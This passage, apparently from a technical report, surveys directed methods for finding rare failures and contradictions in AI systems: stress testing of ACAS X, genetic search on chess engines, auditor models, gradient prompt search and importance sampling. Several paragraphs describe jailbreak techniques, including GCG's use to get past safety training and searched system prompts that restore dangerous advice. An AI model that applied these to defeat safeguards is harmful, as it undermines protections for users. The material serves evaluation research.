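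Testing one requirement can also help with testing others. Waga's tool builds a simplified model of the system as it tests, and reuses that model for other requirements. On average, it found violations of more requirements when a genetic algorithm chose the tests than when it chose them at random. Someone testing a language model against dozens of consistency rules faces a similar task, since questions that expose weak reasoning under one rule may be good starting points for testing another.

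### Stress testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

One of the most serious uses of reinforcement learning for this purpose was in aviation. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS has performed very well, but its unnecessary alerts would increase as air traffic grew, so the US Federal Aviation Administration developed a successor, ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how members of the validation team obtained prototypes of ACAS X and searched for the most likely ways it could allow a near mid-air collision.

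Such a search has to look for failures that are also plausible. Almost any collision avoidance system will fail if both pilots ignore every instruction while their sensors malfunction, but engineers learn little from that. Adaptive stress testing therefore rewards the search at each step with the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and penalizes it if the encounter ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among encounters that end in failure, the most likely one earns the highest total reward.

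Suppose one failure requires three events, each with a probability of 0.1, and another requires a single event with a probability of 0.0001. If everything else is equal, the first has a total log-probability of 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 and the second has ln 0.0001 = −9.2. The search ranks the first failure higher because it is ten times as likely.

The simulator contained detailed models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and the search had almost no control over them. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search supplied only *seeds*, the numbers that start a computer's random number generators. One seed might make a pilot respond late, and another might add an error to an altitude reading. The same sequence of seeds always reproduced the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation without access to the aircraft's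 positions.

The algorithm, *Monte Carlo tree search*, keeps a branching record of the sequences it has tried and repeats four steps:

1. It follows the branches that look most likely to give a high reward.
2. At the end of a branch, it adds a new seed.
3. It plays out the rest of the encounter with randomly chosen seeds.
4. It uses the result to update the estimated value of every earlier choice on that branch.

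Seeds have no useful order. The result from seed 41 doesn't help predict the result from seed 42, so small adjustments like those in simulated annealing would be pointless. The search can still learn which opening sequences tend to end badly and test those more. Stanford AI Lab suggests this arrangement for organisations that don't want to reveal anything about how their system works, and an AI developer could offer outside testers something similar.

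The team tested ACAS X in encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also ran a differential test, which searched for encounters that ACAS X handles worse than the older system, TCAS. They reported the results to the ACAS X developers while it was still under development. The differential test closely resembles a consistency check, because it works by comparing two outputs.

### A genetic search for contradictions in chess

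Fluri and colleagues applied directed search to contradictions with the chess engine Leela. They used the board-transformation rule, limited to rotations of 180°, on boards with the same four pieces for each side and no pawns. The fitness of a board x was the violation score itself,

F(x) = |v(x) − v(R(x))|,

where v is Leela's evaluation and R is the rotation.

The search began with 1,000 random boards and worked as follows:

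1. **Selection.** Boards competed on fitness in tournaments involving 10% of the population, and the best ones became parents.
2. **Crossover.** The program paired parents at random and exchanged some of their pieces. If both players had a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, for example, the two knights could change places with the two bishops.
3. **Mutation.** Each board then underwent one random change. The program might move a piece to an empty square, play a legal move without a capture, replace a type of piece for both players, change the side to move, or turn or flip the whole board.

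After 20 generations, or earlier if a stopping rule applied, the program started again with 1,000 new boards. It continued until it had examined 50,000 positions, the same number as in the random search used for comparison. That was enough for two and a half runs of 20 generations if every board in each generation was new.

The directed search found fewer small contradictions but more large ones. With 1,600 search nodes, the strongest setting in this experiment, about 9% of its boards had evaluations that differed by more than 0.05, compared with about 15% in the random search. Differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2% of boards in the first directed run (roughly 100 boards) and 0.05% in the random search (roughly 25). The directed search's largest advantage at any threshold was a factor of nine. Because genetic algorithms can be erratic, Fluri and colleagues ran the search twice more, and the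 number of failures varied only a little. The second run found a difference greater than 1, larger than any the random search had found.

It is unclear whether the two searches used the same test. The directed search measured only the 180° rotation. In their main random experiment, Fluri and colleagues applied seven rotations and reflections to each board and recorded the largest difference. If the random search in this comparison did the same, each of its boards had seven chances to show a contradiction, which could explain why it found more small ones. It would also have used eight evaluations per board, compared with two for the directed search, so the advantage of directed search for the same number of model calls would be greater than in the published figures.

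The group had earlier announced that the directed search found up to 40 times as many strong failures as the random search, in 0.4% of boards against 0.01%. When the random search finds almost nothing, a few more failures can change this ratio greatly. In a sample of 50,000 boards, 0.01% is five boards, and five more would have cut the ratio to 20. The later figure of nine is better because it comes from the final version of the study, which also repeated the directed search.

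Even a ninefold reduction, from three million queries to about 330,000, is modest compared with the rarity of some failures. But the experiment does show that bad contradictions in Leela are not scattered completely at random. If boards similar to a failing board were no more likely than others to fail, breeding from the worst ones would have gained nothing. How much directed search helps with another model depends on whether inputs similar to its failures produce smaller contradictions. If a contradiction appears on one exact input and similar inputs show no sign of it, directed search is no better than random sampling at finding it.

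### Using one language model to test another

A genetic search over chess positions can move a piece to an empty square and usually get another usable position. Replacing a random word in a question usually produces nonsense, so a genetic search over text needs a better way to make changes, such as using a second language model.

The tester gives this second model some earlier questions with their violation scores and asks for new questions that might score higher. Suppose a forecaster's answers violate the negation rule by 0.02 on a plain question about an election, and by 0.15 on a question with a deadline and two conditions. The second model can propose ten more questions with deadlines and conditions. The tester asks the forecaster each new question and its negation, computes the violation scores, and adds the questions and scores to the list. A language model can also suggest a possible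 reason why a question scored high and use it to write questions on another subject, which a fixed list of mutations can't do.

Fluri and colleagues used part of this method in 2023. They had GPT-4 write paraphrases and some of the forecasting questions for their tests, but they did not use the forecaster's answers to decide what GPT-4 should write next. They also pointed to work by Roi Cohen and colleagues on cross-examination, in which one language model questions another over several turns to expose inconsistencies. In cross-examination, each answer can shape the next question, but Cohen and colleagues used questions whose correct answers were already known.

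Developers now use similar loops to look for bad behaviour in general. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives an "auditor" model a short description of something to investigate, such as whether another model will deceive its user. The auditor invents a situation, talks to the model being tested over many turns, and can go back to an earlier point to try a different message. A third model then scores the transcript. This resembles the aircraft tests, with messages in place of seeds, but a model's judgement is a less reliable score than a measured distance between two aircraft.

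Consistency rules can supply a more objective score, provided that the questions are related in the way the rule requires. In the chess search, a program rotated the boards, so every pair was valid however strange the boards became. Paraphrases are less reliable, and a directed search amplifies their flaws. If one rewording changes "deaths" to "casualties", the violation score will be high and the search will produce more questions with the same flaw. It will tend to find weaknesses in the checker before weaknesses in the model. The safest approach is to let the second model choose the subject of the question and have ordinary code produce the negation or other variant from a fixed template.

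The kinds of questions the second model tends to write also limit the search. If it was trained on much the same text as the model under test, it may not produce the unusual questions on which both would fail. Adding some randomly drawn questions could reveal failures that the second model's questions would miss.

### Unnatural inputs

The pawnless boards that the genetic search produced would hardly ever occur in a game, so critics can fairly ask whether contradictions on them matter.

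*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this objection. An earlier study had reported many contradictions in the Stockfish engine, using positions that included random ones, endgames and checkmate problems, and searching only ten half-moves ahead. Martin and colleagues reproduced those results, then found that Stockfish was much more consistent when they used positions from real games and searched further ahead. For any given position, they found a depth beyond which the transformations they studied no longer changed the evaluation. Most of the discrepancies arose from the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves, and they concluded that this was a feature of how modern engines search and not a bug.

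Their conclusion is persuasive as advice to Stockfish's developers, who have little reason to slow the engine down for positions that nobody plays. But the contradictions are still errors, and Stockfish can also fail badly on realistic positions. Looking 20 half-moves ahead in a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, it gave White a slight advantage of 0.66 pawns. When Martin and colleagues exchanged the colours and mirrored the board, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns, which is usually decisive.

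A tester who cares about ordinary use can build realism into the search. Corso and colleagues describe a score that favours likely disturbances as well as dangerous ones. For contradictions, the search would maximise

V(x) + λp(x),

where V is the violation score, p(x) is the probability of the input in use, and λ sets how much severity the tester will give up for realism. In tests of self-driving cars, one group has penalised simulated drivers for breaking traffic rules, so that the car can't fail merely because everyone else drives absurdly. For language models, the tester could start with real user questions and allow only small edits.

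Limiting a search to ordinary inputs is not always desirable. An attacker will use whatever input works, however strange, and a tester who excludes strange inputs would miss the failures they cause.

### Many copies of one failure

A directed search can also spend most of its budget rediscovering the same weakness. The descendants of a failing chess board share most of its pieces, so the 100 or so boards above the 0.5 threshold may reflect far fewer than 100 separate problems in Leela.

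The simplest remedy is to restart with a new random population, as Fluri and colleagues did. Another is to reject inputs that are too similar to earlier ones, as some path-planning methods do. The tester can also measure how evenly the tests cover the space of possible inputs. One such measure, *star discrepancy*, is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If 90% of the tests fall in a region that makes up a quarter of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.65, and the search has neglected the rest. Coverage is easier to measure for a car, whose speed and position are numbers, than for questions in English, where the tester must first decide what makes two questions similar.

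Repeated failures have some value if they reveal what they have in common. Corso and colleagues describe a genetic search that evolves short descriptions of disturbances instead of individual ones, and scores each description based on the average result of the tests that fit it. A description such as "the vehicle in front brakes twice within three seconds" covers thousands of individual drives and is much more informative to an engineer than a list of them. A similar search over questions might find that a forecaster contradicts itself whenever a question contains two deadlines. The developer could then confirm this with a few dozen new questions of that kind.

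## The case for gradients and other access to the model's internals

Each test in a black-box search returns one violation score. If a question contains 20 words that the tester could change, the score doesn't show which word to change or what to replace it with, so the tester has to find out by trial and error. A tester with white-box access can instead compute the *gradient* of the score, which estimates how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use in training, computes the whole gradient by working backwards through the network from its output, and takes roughly as much computation as two more calls to the model.

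### Differentiating the negation rule

Let f(x) be the model's probability for an event and f(x′) its probability for the negation. The violation score is

V = |f(x) + f(x′) − 1|.

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Suppose the word w appears in both questions, and write e(w) for its embedding. The gradient of V with respect to that embedding is

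g = s · (∇f(x) + ∇f(x′)),

where s is +1 if the two probabilities add up to more than 1 and −1 if they add up to less. Replacing w with another word v changes the score by approximately

ΔV ≈ g · (e(v) − e(w)).

Once the tester has g, a single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every word in the vocabulary.

If the model answers 0.55 to "Will the senate pass the bill by June?" and 0.52 to "Will the senate fail to pass the bill by June?", then V is 0.07 and s is +1. The table shows three possible replacements for "bill", with invented numbers.

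| Replacement | Estimated change in f(x) | Estimated change in f(x′) | Estimated score | Score from real calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treaty | +0.02 | +0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| amendment | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| budget | −0.10 | +0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

"Budget" has the largest effect on each answer, but the two effects nearly cancel, as they should in a consistent model. The other two words push both probabilities up, which breaks the rule. The estimate ranks "treaty" first, but the real calls show that "amendment" is worse. A linear estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a jump to a point where the slope may be quite different. The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist words, then runs the model on both questions for each shortlisted word.

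The shortlist still saves a lot of work. With 20 replaceable positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 2 million possible single replacements. At two calls each, testing them all would take 4 million calls, while testing only the 100 ranked highest takes 200. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced this way of ranking replacements, to make text classifiers fail by changing single characters. As the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, one backward pass takes the place of a separate call for every possible replacement.

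The search must change both questions together. If it put "treaty" into the first question only, the model might answer 0.80 for the treaty passing and 0.52 for the bill failing. The score would rise to 0.32, but the two answers would concern different events and could both be right. As with faulty paraphrases, a directed search would soon produce little besides these false contradictions. To prevent this, the program must keep one slot for the word, fill both questions from it, and add up the gradients from every place where the slot appears. It must also leave the words that express the negation unchanged.

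### Paraphrased court cases

Fluri and colleagues used cases from the European Court of Human Rights to test whether looking inside a model helps to find contradictions. Each case is a list of facts in ordinary language, from which the model predicts whether there was a breach of human rights. Legal-BERT, a small language model trained on legal text, encodes each fact, and an attention layer then weights the facts before the final decision. The classifier was right in about 82% of test cases.

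The group had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact at a time in 500 cases, and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. In the black-box version, they picked ten facts at random from each case and tried three paraphrases of each, for 30 tests per case. The model being tested was very consistent, and its decision flipped only where its original probability had been close to 50%.

In the white-box version, they paraphrased only the fact with the most attention weight, again in three ways, so each case had three tests. The decision flipped in 50% of the cases where the model had originally predicted no breach. Flips in the other direction occurred in 7% of cases. The white-box version produced much more severe contradictions with a tenth as many tests per case.

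The experiment used attention weights, not gradients, on an older and very small model. It also involved no step-by-step search, because the researchers chose a fact once and never used the results to choose another. It supports the narrower claim that knowing which part of the input a model relies on helps a tester decide what to change. A black-box tester might learn much the same by deleting each fact in turn and measuring how far the prediction moves, which would take one call to the model per fact. Fluri and colleagues also cite their chess experiment as evidence for white-box search, but its genetic search used only the engine's evaluations.

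### Fairness tests

Fairness testing provides evidence about gradients themselves. It checks a rule that links two inputs. If two applicants differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, the model should make the same decision about both. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that white-box methods, which follow the gradient toward inputs where the decision is about to change, had far outperformed the existing black-box methods.

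They then asked how much of this advantage a tester could recover without the weights. Their tool estimates the gradient by changing one attribute at a time by a small amount h and computing

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h.

For f(x) = x² at x = 2, changing x by 0.001 gives an estimated slope of (f(2.001) − f(2)) / 0.001 = 4.001, and the true slope is 4. Estimating the gradient for an input with n attributes takes n + 1 calls to the model, one for the original input and one for each changed attribute. On 14 benchmarks, the fairness-testing tool that uses these estimates performed almost as well as the best white-box method and found about 15 times as many unfair decisions as AEQUITAS, an earlier black-box method.

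The benefit evidently came from having a gradient, whatever its source. But the applicants in these datasets had only about a dozen attributes, whereas a 20-word question with 4,000 numbers in each word's embedding would need 80,001 calls for one gradient. Public interfaces also accept words, not slightly altered embeddings. Access to the weights therefore makes a much larger difference for language models than for tables of applicants.

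### Making neural controllers fail

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, used gradients to search for failures in a simulated steam condenser controlled by a neural network. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second, and the search could vary the steam flow only between 3.99 and 4.01. They ran each method 50 times, for up to 60 seconds each.

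| Search method | Runs that found a failure | Average simulations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 62 |

Because the limit was on time, the comparison includes the time spent computing gradients. In the failures found, the pressure left its permitted band by only about 0.002 on average, but each search stopped as soon as it found one.

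On its own, gradient descent reduced the requirement score from around 0.2 to less than 0.0004 from three different starting inputs, then stalled just short of a failure. It can get stuck because it accepts only improvements, so it also needs a method that supplies new starting points. The survey *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises the comparison for leaving out other black-box and white-box methods. The experiment does show that two basic searches that were making no progress can succeed with the help of gradients.

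A more recent method does without gradients from the real system. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, tested a levitating magnet with a neural controller. Their program works in a loop:

1. It fits a neural network to records of how the system has behaved, and simplifies the network into formulas.
2. It uses the gradients of those formulas to design an input that should break the requirement.
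3. It tries this input on the real system.
4. If the system passes, the program adds the new record to its data and starts again.

On one requirement, this method found a failure in all ten runs, after an average of 2.4 experiments on the real system. The best average among other tools in a 2024 competition was 31, and several tools never found a failure. On another requirement, the method succeeded in only six of ten runs within its limit of ten experiments. Another tool, FReaK, succeeded every time but needed more than 160 experiments on average. Kötz and colleagues took the other tools' figures from the competition's report and did not rerun the tools.

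They also had to deal with a score that takes the highest or lowest of many values, and so changes abruptly when a different value becomes the extreme one. They replaced the maximum of a₁, …, aₘ with

(1/k) ln(exp(ka₁) + … + exp(kaₘ)),

which is smooth and approaches the true maximum as k grows. For the values 1 and 3, with k = 2, it gives 3.009. The same formula could smooth a paraphrase score that takes the largest gap between any two versions of a question.

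### Searching for prompts

Gradient search over text became a tool for auditing language models in 2023. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that would make GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small by current standards, produce a chosen output. Their algorithm, ARCA, picks one position in the prompt and ranks every possible token (a word or piece of a word) by a linear estimate of how well it would work there. It then runs the model on the highest-ranked tokens, keeps the best one and moves to the next position.

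ARCA averages the slopes at several random tokens, because a slope measured at one token poorly predicts the effect of distant ones. For toxic outputs three tokens long, this raised the share of attempts that found a working prompt for GPT-2 to 58%, from 29% with an older method that measured the slope only at the current token. These figures exclude outputs that no method produced.

When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity, the search also exploited the network's errors, returning text that it wrongly rated as toxic. They switched to a simpler score that rates each word separately. Many of the prompts were also gibberish, and the group made these less common by penalising text to which the model assigned a low probability.

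Jones and colleagues left open how to search for failures that no single prompt and output can reveal, and contradictions are failures of this kind. A suitable score already existed. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, tested models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so they used the score

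max(0, p(A contradicts B) − p(B contradicts A)).

They searched by editing sentences without using input gradients. In the pair "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something", changing "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence raised the score from 0.01 to 0.92. With the gradient of this score, a tester could rank such edits before trying them. Pres and colleagues propose a similar score over linked answers as a training objective. A search would differentiate that score with respect to the words instead of the model's weights, which are what training adjusts.

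The best-known successor to these methods is *greedy coordinate gradient*, or GCG, which attackers use to get past a model's safety training. It starts with random tokens, uses the gradient to choose promising swaps at random positions, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The gradient may not be worth computing for very short prompts. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that building a prompt one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step, generally beat GCG for prompts of up to three tokens, while GCG was the best method tested on longer prompts.

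Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026, *ADAPT*) searched for text that activates a chosen feature inside a small open model. They found that GCG's success depended heavily on its starting prompt. Their method starts from several separate groups of plausible text and mixes gradient-guided swaps with words to which the model assigns high probability. It consistently outperformed GCG and two other methods.

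Gradient search can still fail on current models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a search for a 20-token system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's request) that would make models give dangerous advice again after they had been trained not to. The search tested 64 token swaps at each step, and it succeeded on versions of Gemma and OLMo but not on Qwen.

### Flat scores and long reasoning

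A gradient can't guide a search where the score is flat. Many models compute a probability p by mapping an internal number z into the range from 0 to 1, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The slope of this function is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The gradient is therefore smallest where the model is most confident, even if its confident answers contradict each other.

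With white-box access, the tester can avoid this problem by using |z(x) + z(x′)| as the score. It is zero exactly when the two probabilities add up to one, and it does not flatten as the model becomes more confident. Fairness testers met the same problem. According to *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a method called NeuronFair reduces it by targeting biased neurons.

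A model's written forecasts have flat regions for another reason. Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often answered in multiples of 5%, so a small change to a question usually doesn't change the written number. The tester can instead average the numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. If the model would write 70% with probability 0.6 and 75% with probability 0.4, the average is 72%, and it changes smoothly as those probabilities change.

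Long reasoning is a more serious difficulty. Before answering, a model may write thousands of words, choosing each from a list of possibilities. A tiny change in the question either leaves a choice as it was or switches it to a different word, so a tester has no usable gradient from the question to the final answer. Jones and colleagues solved this problem for short outputs by fixing the output's words and differentiating their probability. The tester could also record one chain of reasoning, hold it fixed and compute how the final answer depends on the question. But the model may reason differently about the edited question, so the estimate could be badly wrong, and the tester would have to run the model again to see whether it contradicts itself.

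The tester could also average over many chains of reasoning. If r is the text that the model writes and a is the probability it states at the end, then

∇E[a] = E[a · ∇ ln P(r | x)].

This is correct on average, but for long texts it is so noisy that a useful estimate may take a very large number of runs. For models that reason at length, it may well be better to use those runs to try new questions in a black-box search.

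### Searching on a substitute model

A developer can run a gradient search on its own model. An outsider without the weights can run the search on an open model instead and try the resulting questions on the closed model, as Kötz and colleagues did with their learned copy of the magnet.

Failures carry over between models to some extent. Jones and colleagues took 100 prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, a much larger model, which produced toxic text for 20 of them. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, prompts found on a related Gemma model brought back dangerous advice in 41% and 44% of answers from two models not used in the search.

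Minervini and Riedel found the same tendency with contradictions. They picked the 100 sentence pairs on which one model was most inconsistent, and added each pair in reverse order. A second model was right 87% of the time on the ordinary test set but only 72% of the time on these pairs. Part of that drop may have come from the reversed pairs, which might be harder for any model.

There are also reasons to expect transfer to fail. Cardoso and colleagues rule out substitute models for their own task because the internal features they study are specific to each model. A weaker model may contradict itself because it misunderstands negation, which a stronger model handles easily.

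Even a low rate of transfer could be useful. If random questions expose a contradiction once in 10,000 attempts, and questions found on a substitute do so once in 1,000, then using the substitute makes each call to the closed model ten times as likely to expose one. Any contradiction in the closed model's answers is genuine, wherever the question came from. If none appears, the reason may be that the substitute has different weaknesses from the closed model.

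## The case for reweighted search that also measures a failure rate

A directed search can measure a failure rate as well as find failures, provided the tester knows how strongly the search favoured each input. The tester can then correct for this, a method called *importance sampling*. If half the questions in a search produce contradictions, and the search picked those questions 500 times as often as users ask them, the rate in ordinary use is 50% divided by 500, or 0.1%.

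### How the weights work

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, and let c(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

r = Σ p(x) · c(x).

The tester draws inputs from another distribution, q, which favours likely failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

r = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, where each failure counts as its *importance weight*, p(x)/q(x). The tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of draws. For this to work, q must give some probability to every input on which the model can fail.

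Suppose a forecaster contradicts itself on every question with two deadlines and on no others, and such questions make up 0.1% of what users ask. The tester draws half the test questions from this group. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 draws, about 500 questions fail, and the estimate is

(500 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The standard error is about 3% of the rate. Random sampling would need about a million draws to match it. The tester's suspicion about two-deadline questions doesn't have to be entirely right. If the model failed on only a tenth of them, the tester would find about 50 failures and the estimate would correctly fall to 0.01%.

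The genetic search for contradictions in chess can't supply these weights, because after several generations of selection and mutation it is hard to calculate how likely the search was to produce a particular board. The calculation is much easier for questions built from templates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a test on school mathematics problems whose details a program can vary. A small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the mistakes. The cross-entropy method adjusted the sampling to favour those inputs, and weighting the results then gave estimates of error rates from 0.1% to 0.01%, with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Random sampling would need 10 million to 100 million answers for that precision.

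### How a wrong estimate can look precise

Now suppose the forecaster also contradicts itself on every question with a double negative, and these make up another 0.2% of what users ask. The true failure rate is then 0.3%. If q never produces a double negative, the estimate stays at 0.1%, still with a standard error of 3%, and nothing in the results shows that two-thirds of the failures are missing.

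Giving the missing questions a tiny probability hardly helps. If q produces a double negative once in 100,000 draws, each one has a weight of 0.002/0.00001 = 200. About 99 in 100 tests of 1,000 draws will contain none and give an estimate of 0.1%. When a test contains one, that question adds 200/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to 20.1%. The average over many tests is the correct 0.3%, but almost no individual test comes close to it.

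Testers often look for this problem by calculating an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², from the weights w of the failures. This version of the measure reflects how uneven the weights are, not how clustered the questions are, and it falls when a few failures dominate the estimate. In the 99 tests without a double negative, however, all 500 or so failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is about 500, the highest it can be. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the observed weights can't certify that the search covered failures it never produced.

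A common safeguard is to draw half the inputs from ordinary use. Then q(x) is always at least half of p(x), so no weight can exceed 2. A test of 1,000 draws will contain one double negative on average, which adds the correct 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, but 37% of tests will contain none. Testing this way finds an unsuspected type of failure no faster than random sampling with half as many draws.

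### Learning where to look from weaker versions

A tester who has never seen the model fail has little basis for choosing q. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by studying weaker versions of the system under test. They tested AI agents in two simulations. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body that started in a random pose, and failed if the body fell.

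The typical driving agent failed about once in 1,000 episodes. The typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000, and its whole training had taken only about 300,000. Failures this rare are too few to train a network to predict them. But agents fail much more often earlier in training, and the group already had records of those failures. They used these to train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the track or pose, the stage of training and, where it applied, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

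To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. To measure the failure rate, they needed a weaker preference for likely failures, because always choosing the highest prediction would give most failures almost no chance of being sampled. They drew tracks or poses at random and ran the agent on each with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure.

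The square root comes from the variance of the estimate, which depends on

Σ p(x)² · f(x)/q(x).

This sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f(x). If the agent crashes 1% of the time on one track and 0.01% of the time on another equally common track, the tester should run the more dangerous track ten times as often. Running it a hundred times as often would give each rare crash on the safer track too large a weight.

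A failure on x then counts as Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over a large random sample. The formula doesn't contain p(x), because the inputs already came from ordinary use. This matters for language models, since nobody knows the exact probability that a user will ask a particular question. A tester can draw questions from a log of real use, score each one with a predictor that takes less compute than the model, and send only some of them to the model.

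For example, a predictor might assign a failure probability of 0.25 to 1% of the questions and 0.0001 to the rest. The tester would send the model half of the risky questions and one in 100 of the others. Z is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149, and about a third of the questions sent come from the risky 1%. A contradiction counts as 0.03 of a failure on a risky question and as 1.49 failures on any other.

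The table shows how many episodes Uesato and colleagues needed to find a failure and to estimate the failure rate. The search figures are medians over five agents. The rate figures are the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts.

| Task | Random sampling | With the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
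| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Measure the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Measure the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor saves much less time in measuring the failure rate than in finding a failure, because a search needs to find only one weakness, while the rate depends on all of them. Training the predictor also takes time, which reduces the gain. Random sampling took 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while the predictor took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, so the overall speed-up was 61-fold.

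The predictor also helped the group choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random sampling.

This approach assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when the failures are unrelated. In their simulations, the failures were related but did not match exactly. They also tried replaying the starting poses from which earlier versions had fallen. This usually beat random sampling, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others. The predictor worked better because it could generalise to new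 poses that resembled the old ones.

The group confirmed its estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid ones. A tester with a new model won't have a large random sample to check against. The group suggests running random sampling alongside the weighted search and trusting the random estimate if the random sample contains several failures. This at worst doubles the amount of testing.

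The same approach could work for contradictions. The chess engine Leela contradicts itself more often when it examines fewer nodes, which also takes less compute. A tester could therefore train a predictor on searches with few nodes and use it to choose which positions to test with more. For a language model, the weaker versions could be earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) or smaller models from the same family, which the developer is more likely to have than an outside tester.

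### Multilevel splitting

Uesato and colleagues' agents either failed or didn't, so the group couldn't tell which successful episodes had come close to failure. A violation score gives the tester this information, and *multilevel splitting* uses it to reach a rare failure through a series of more likely steps. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the general formula. For a score S and rising levels L₁, L₂ and L₃, it is

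Pr(S ≥ L₃) = Pr(S ≥ L₁) × Pr(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × Pr(S ≥ L₃ | S ≥ L₂).

A typical version works as follows:

1. The tester draws 1,000 inputs at random and scores them.
2. The 100 highest-scoring inputs survive, and the lowest score among them becomes the next level.
3. A program makes small random changes to the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again. It rejects any change that takes the score below the level, and it chooses the changes so that common inputs remain more frequent than unusual ones, in the same proportions as in the original distribution.
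4. The tester repeats the last two steps until at least a tenth of the inputs reach the target score.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long answer. The score was the number of tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the top tenth of random prompts produced answers of at least 492 tokens. A tenth of the prompts above that level reached 1,022, and a tenth of the prompts above 1,022 reached 2,243. Of the last 1,000 prompts, 23.3% reached the target of 6,000. The estimated rate was

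0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or 2.33 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 calls, because each new set of 1,000 reused the 100 survivors. A random sample of 3,700 prompts would have contained about one answer that long.

In four tests on open models where random sampling was also practical, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. Eshra and colleagues don't claim to have shown the same accuracy for much rarer events. Their prompts also had little to do with real use, since a program made them by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using a small language model's vocabulary. Using a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100, so the results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but not for predicting how often users will see failures.

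To search for contradictions, the tester would replace answer length with the violation score. If a model rounds its forecasts to multiples of 5%, many questions will have exactly the same score, and the "top tenth" may include 300 of the 1,000 questions. Eshra and colleagues warn that such ties can bias the estimate, and their program doesn't correct for them.

Splitting, like any directed search, also has no guidance when inputs similar to a failure score zero. If a model has such an isolated contradiction on one question in 10,000, the first 1,000 questions have only about a 10% chance of including it, so splitting would usually leave it out of the estimate with no sign that anything was missing. Parulekar and Liu, who ran their own splitting on a model's internal activations, report that importance sampling over text often finds no triggering input for the rarest events and returns an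 estimate of zero.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a failure can be rare because few inputs cause it or because the model rarely gives the bad answer to any particular input. If f(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x, the overall failure rate is the average of f(x) over the input distribution.

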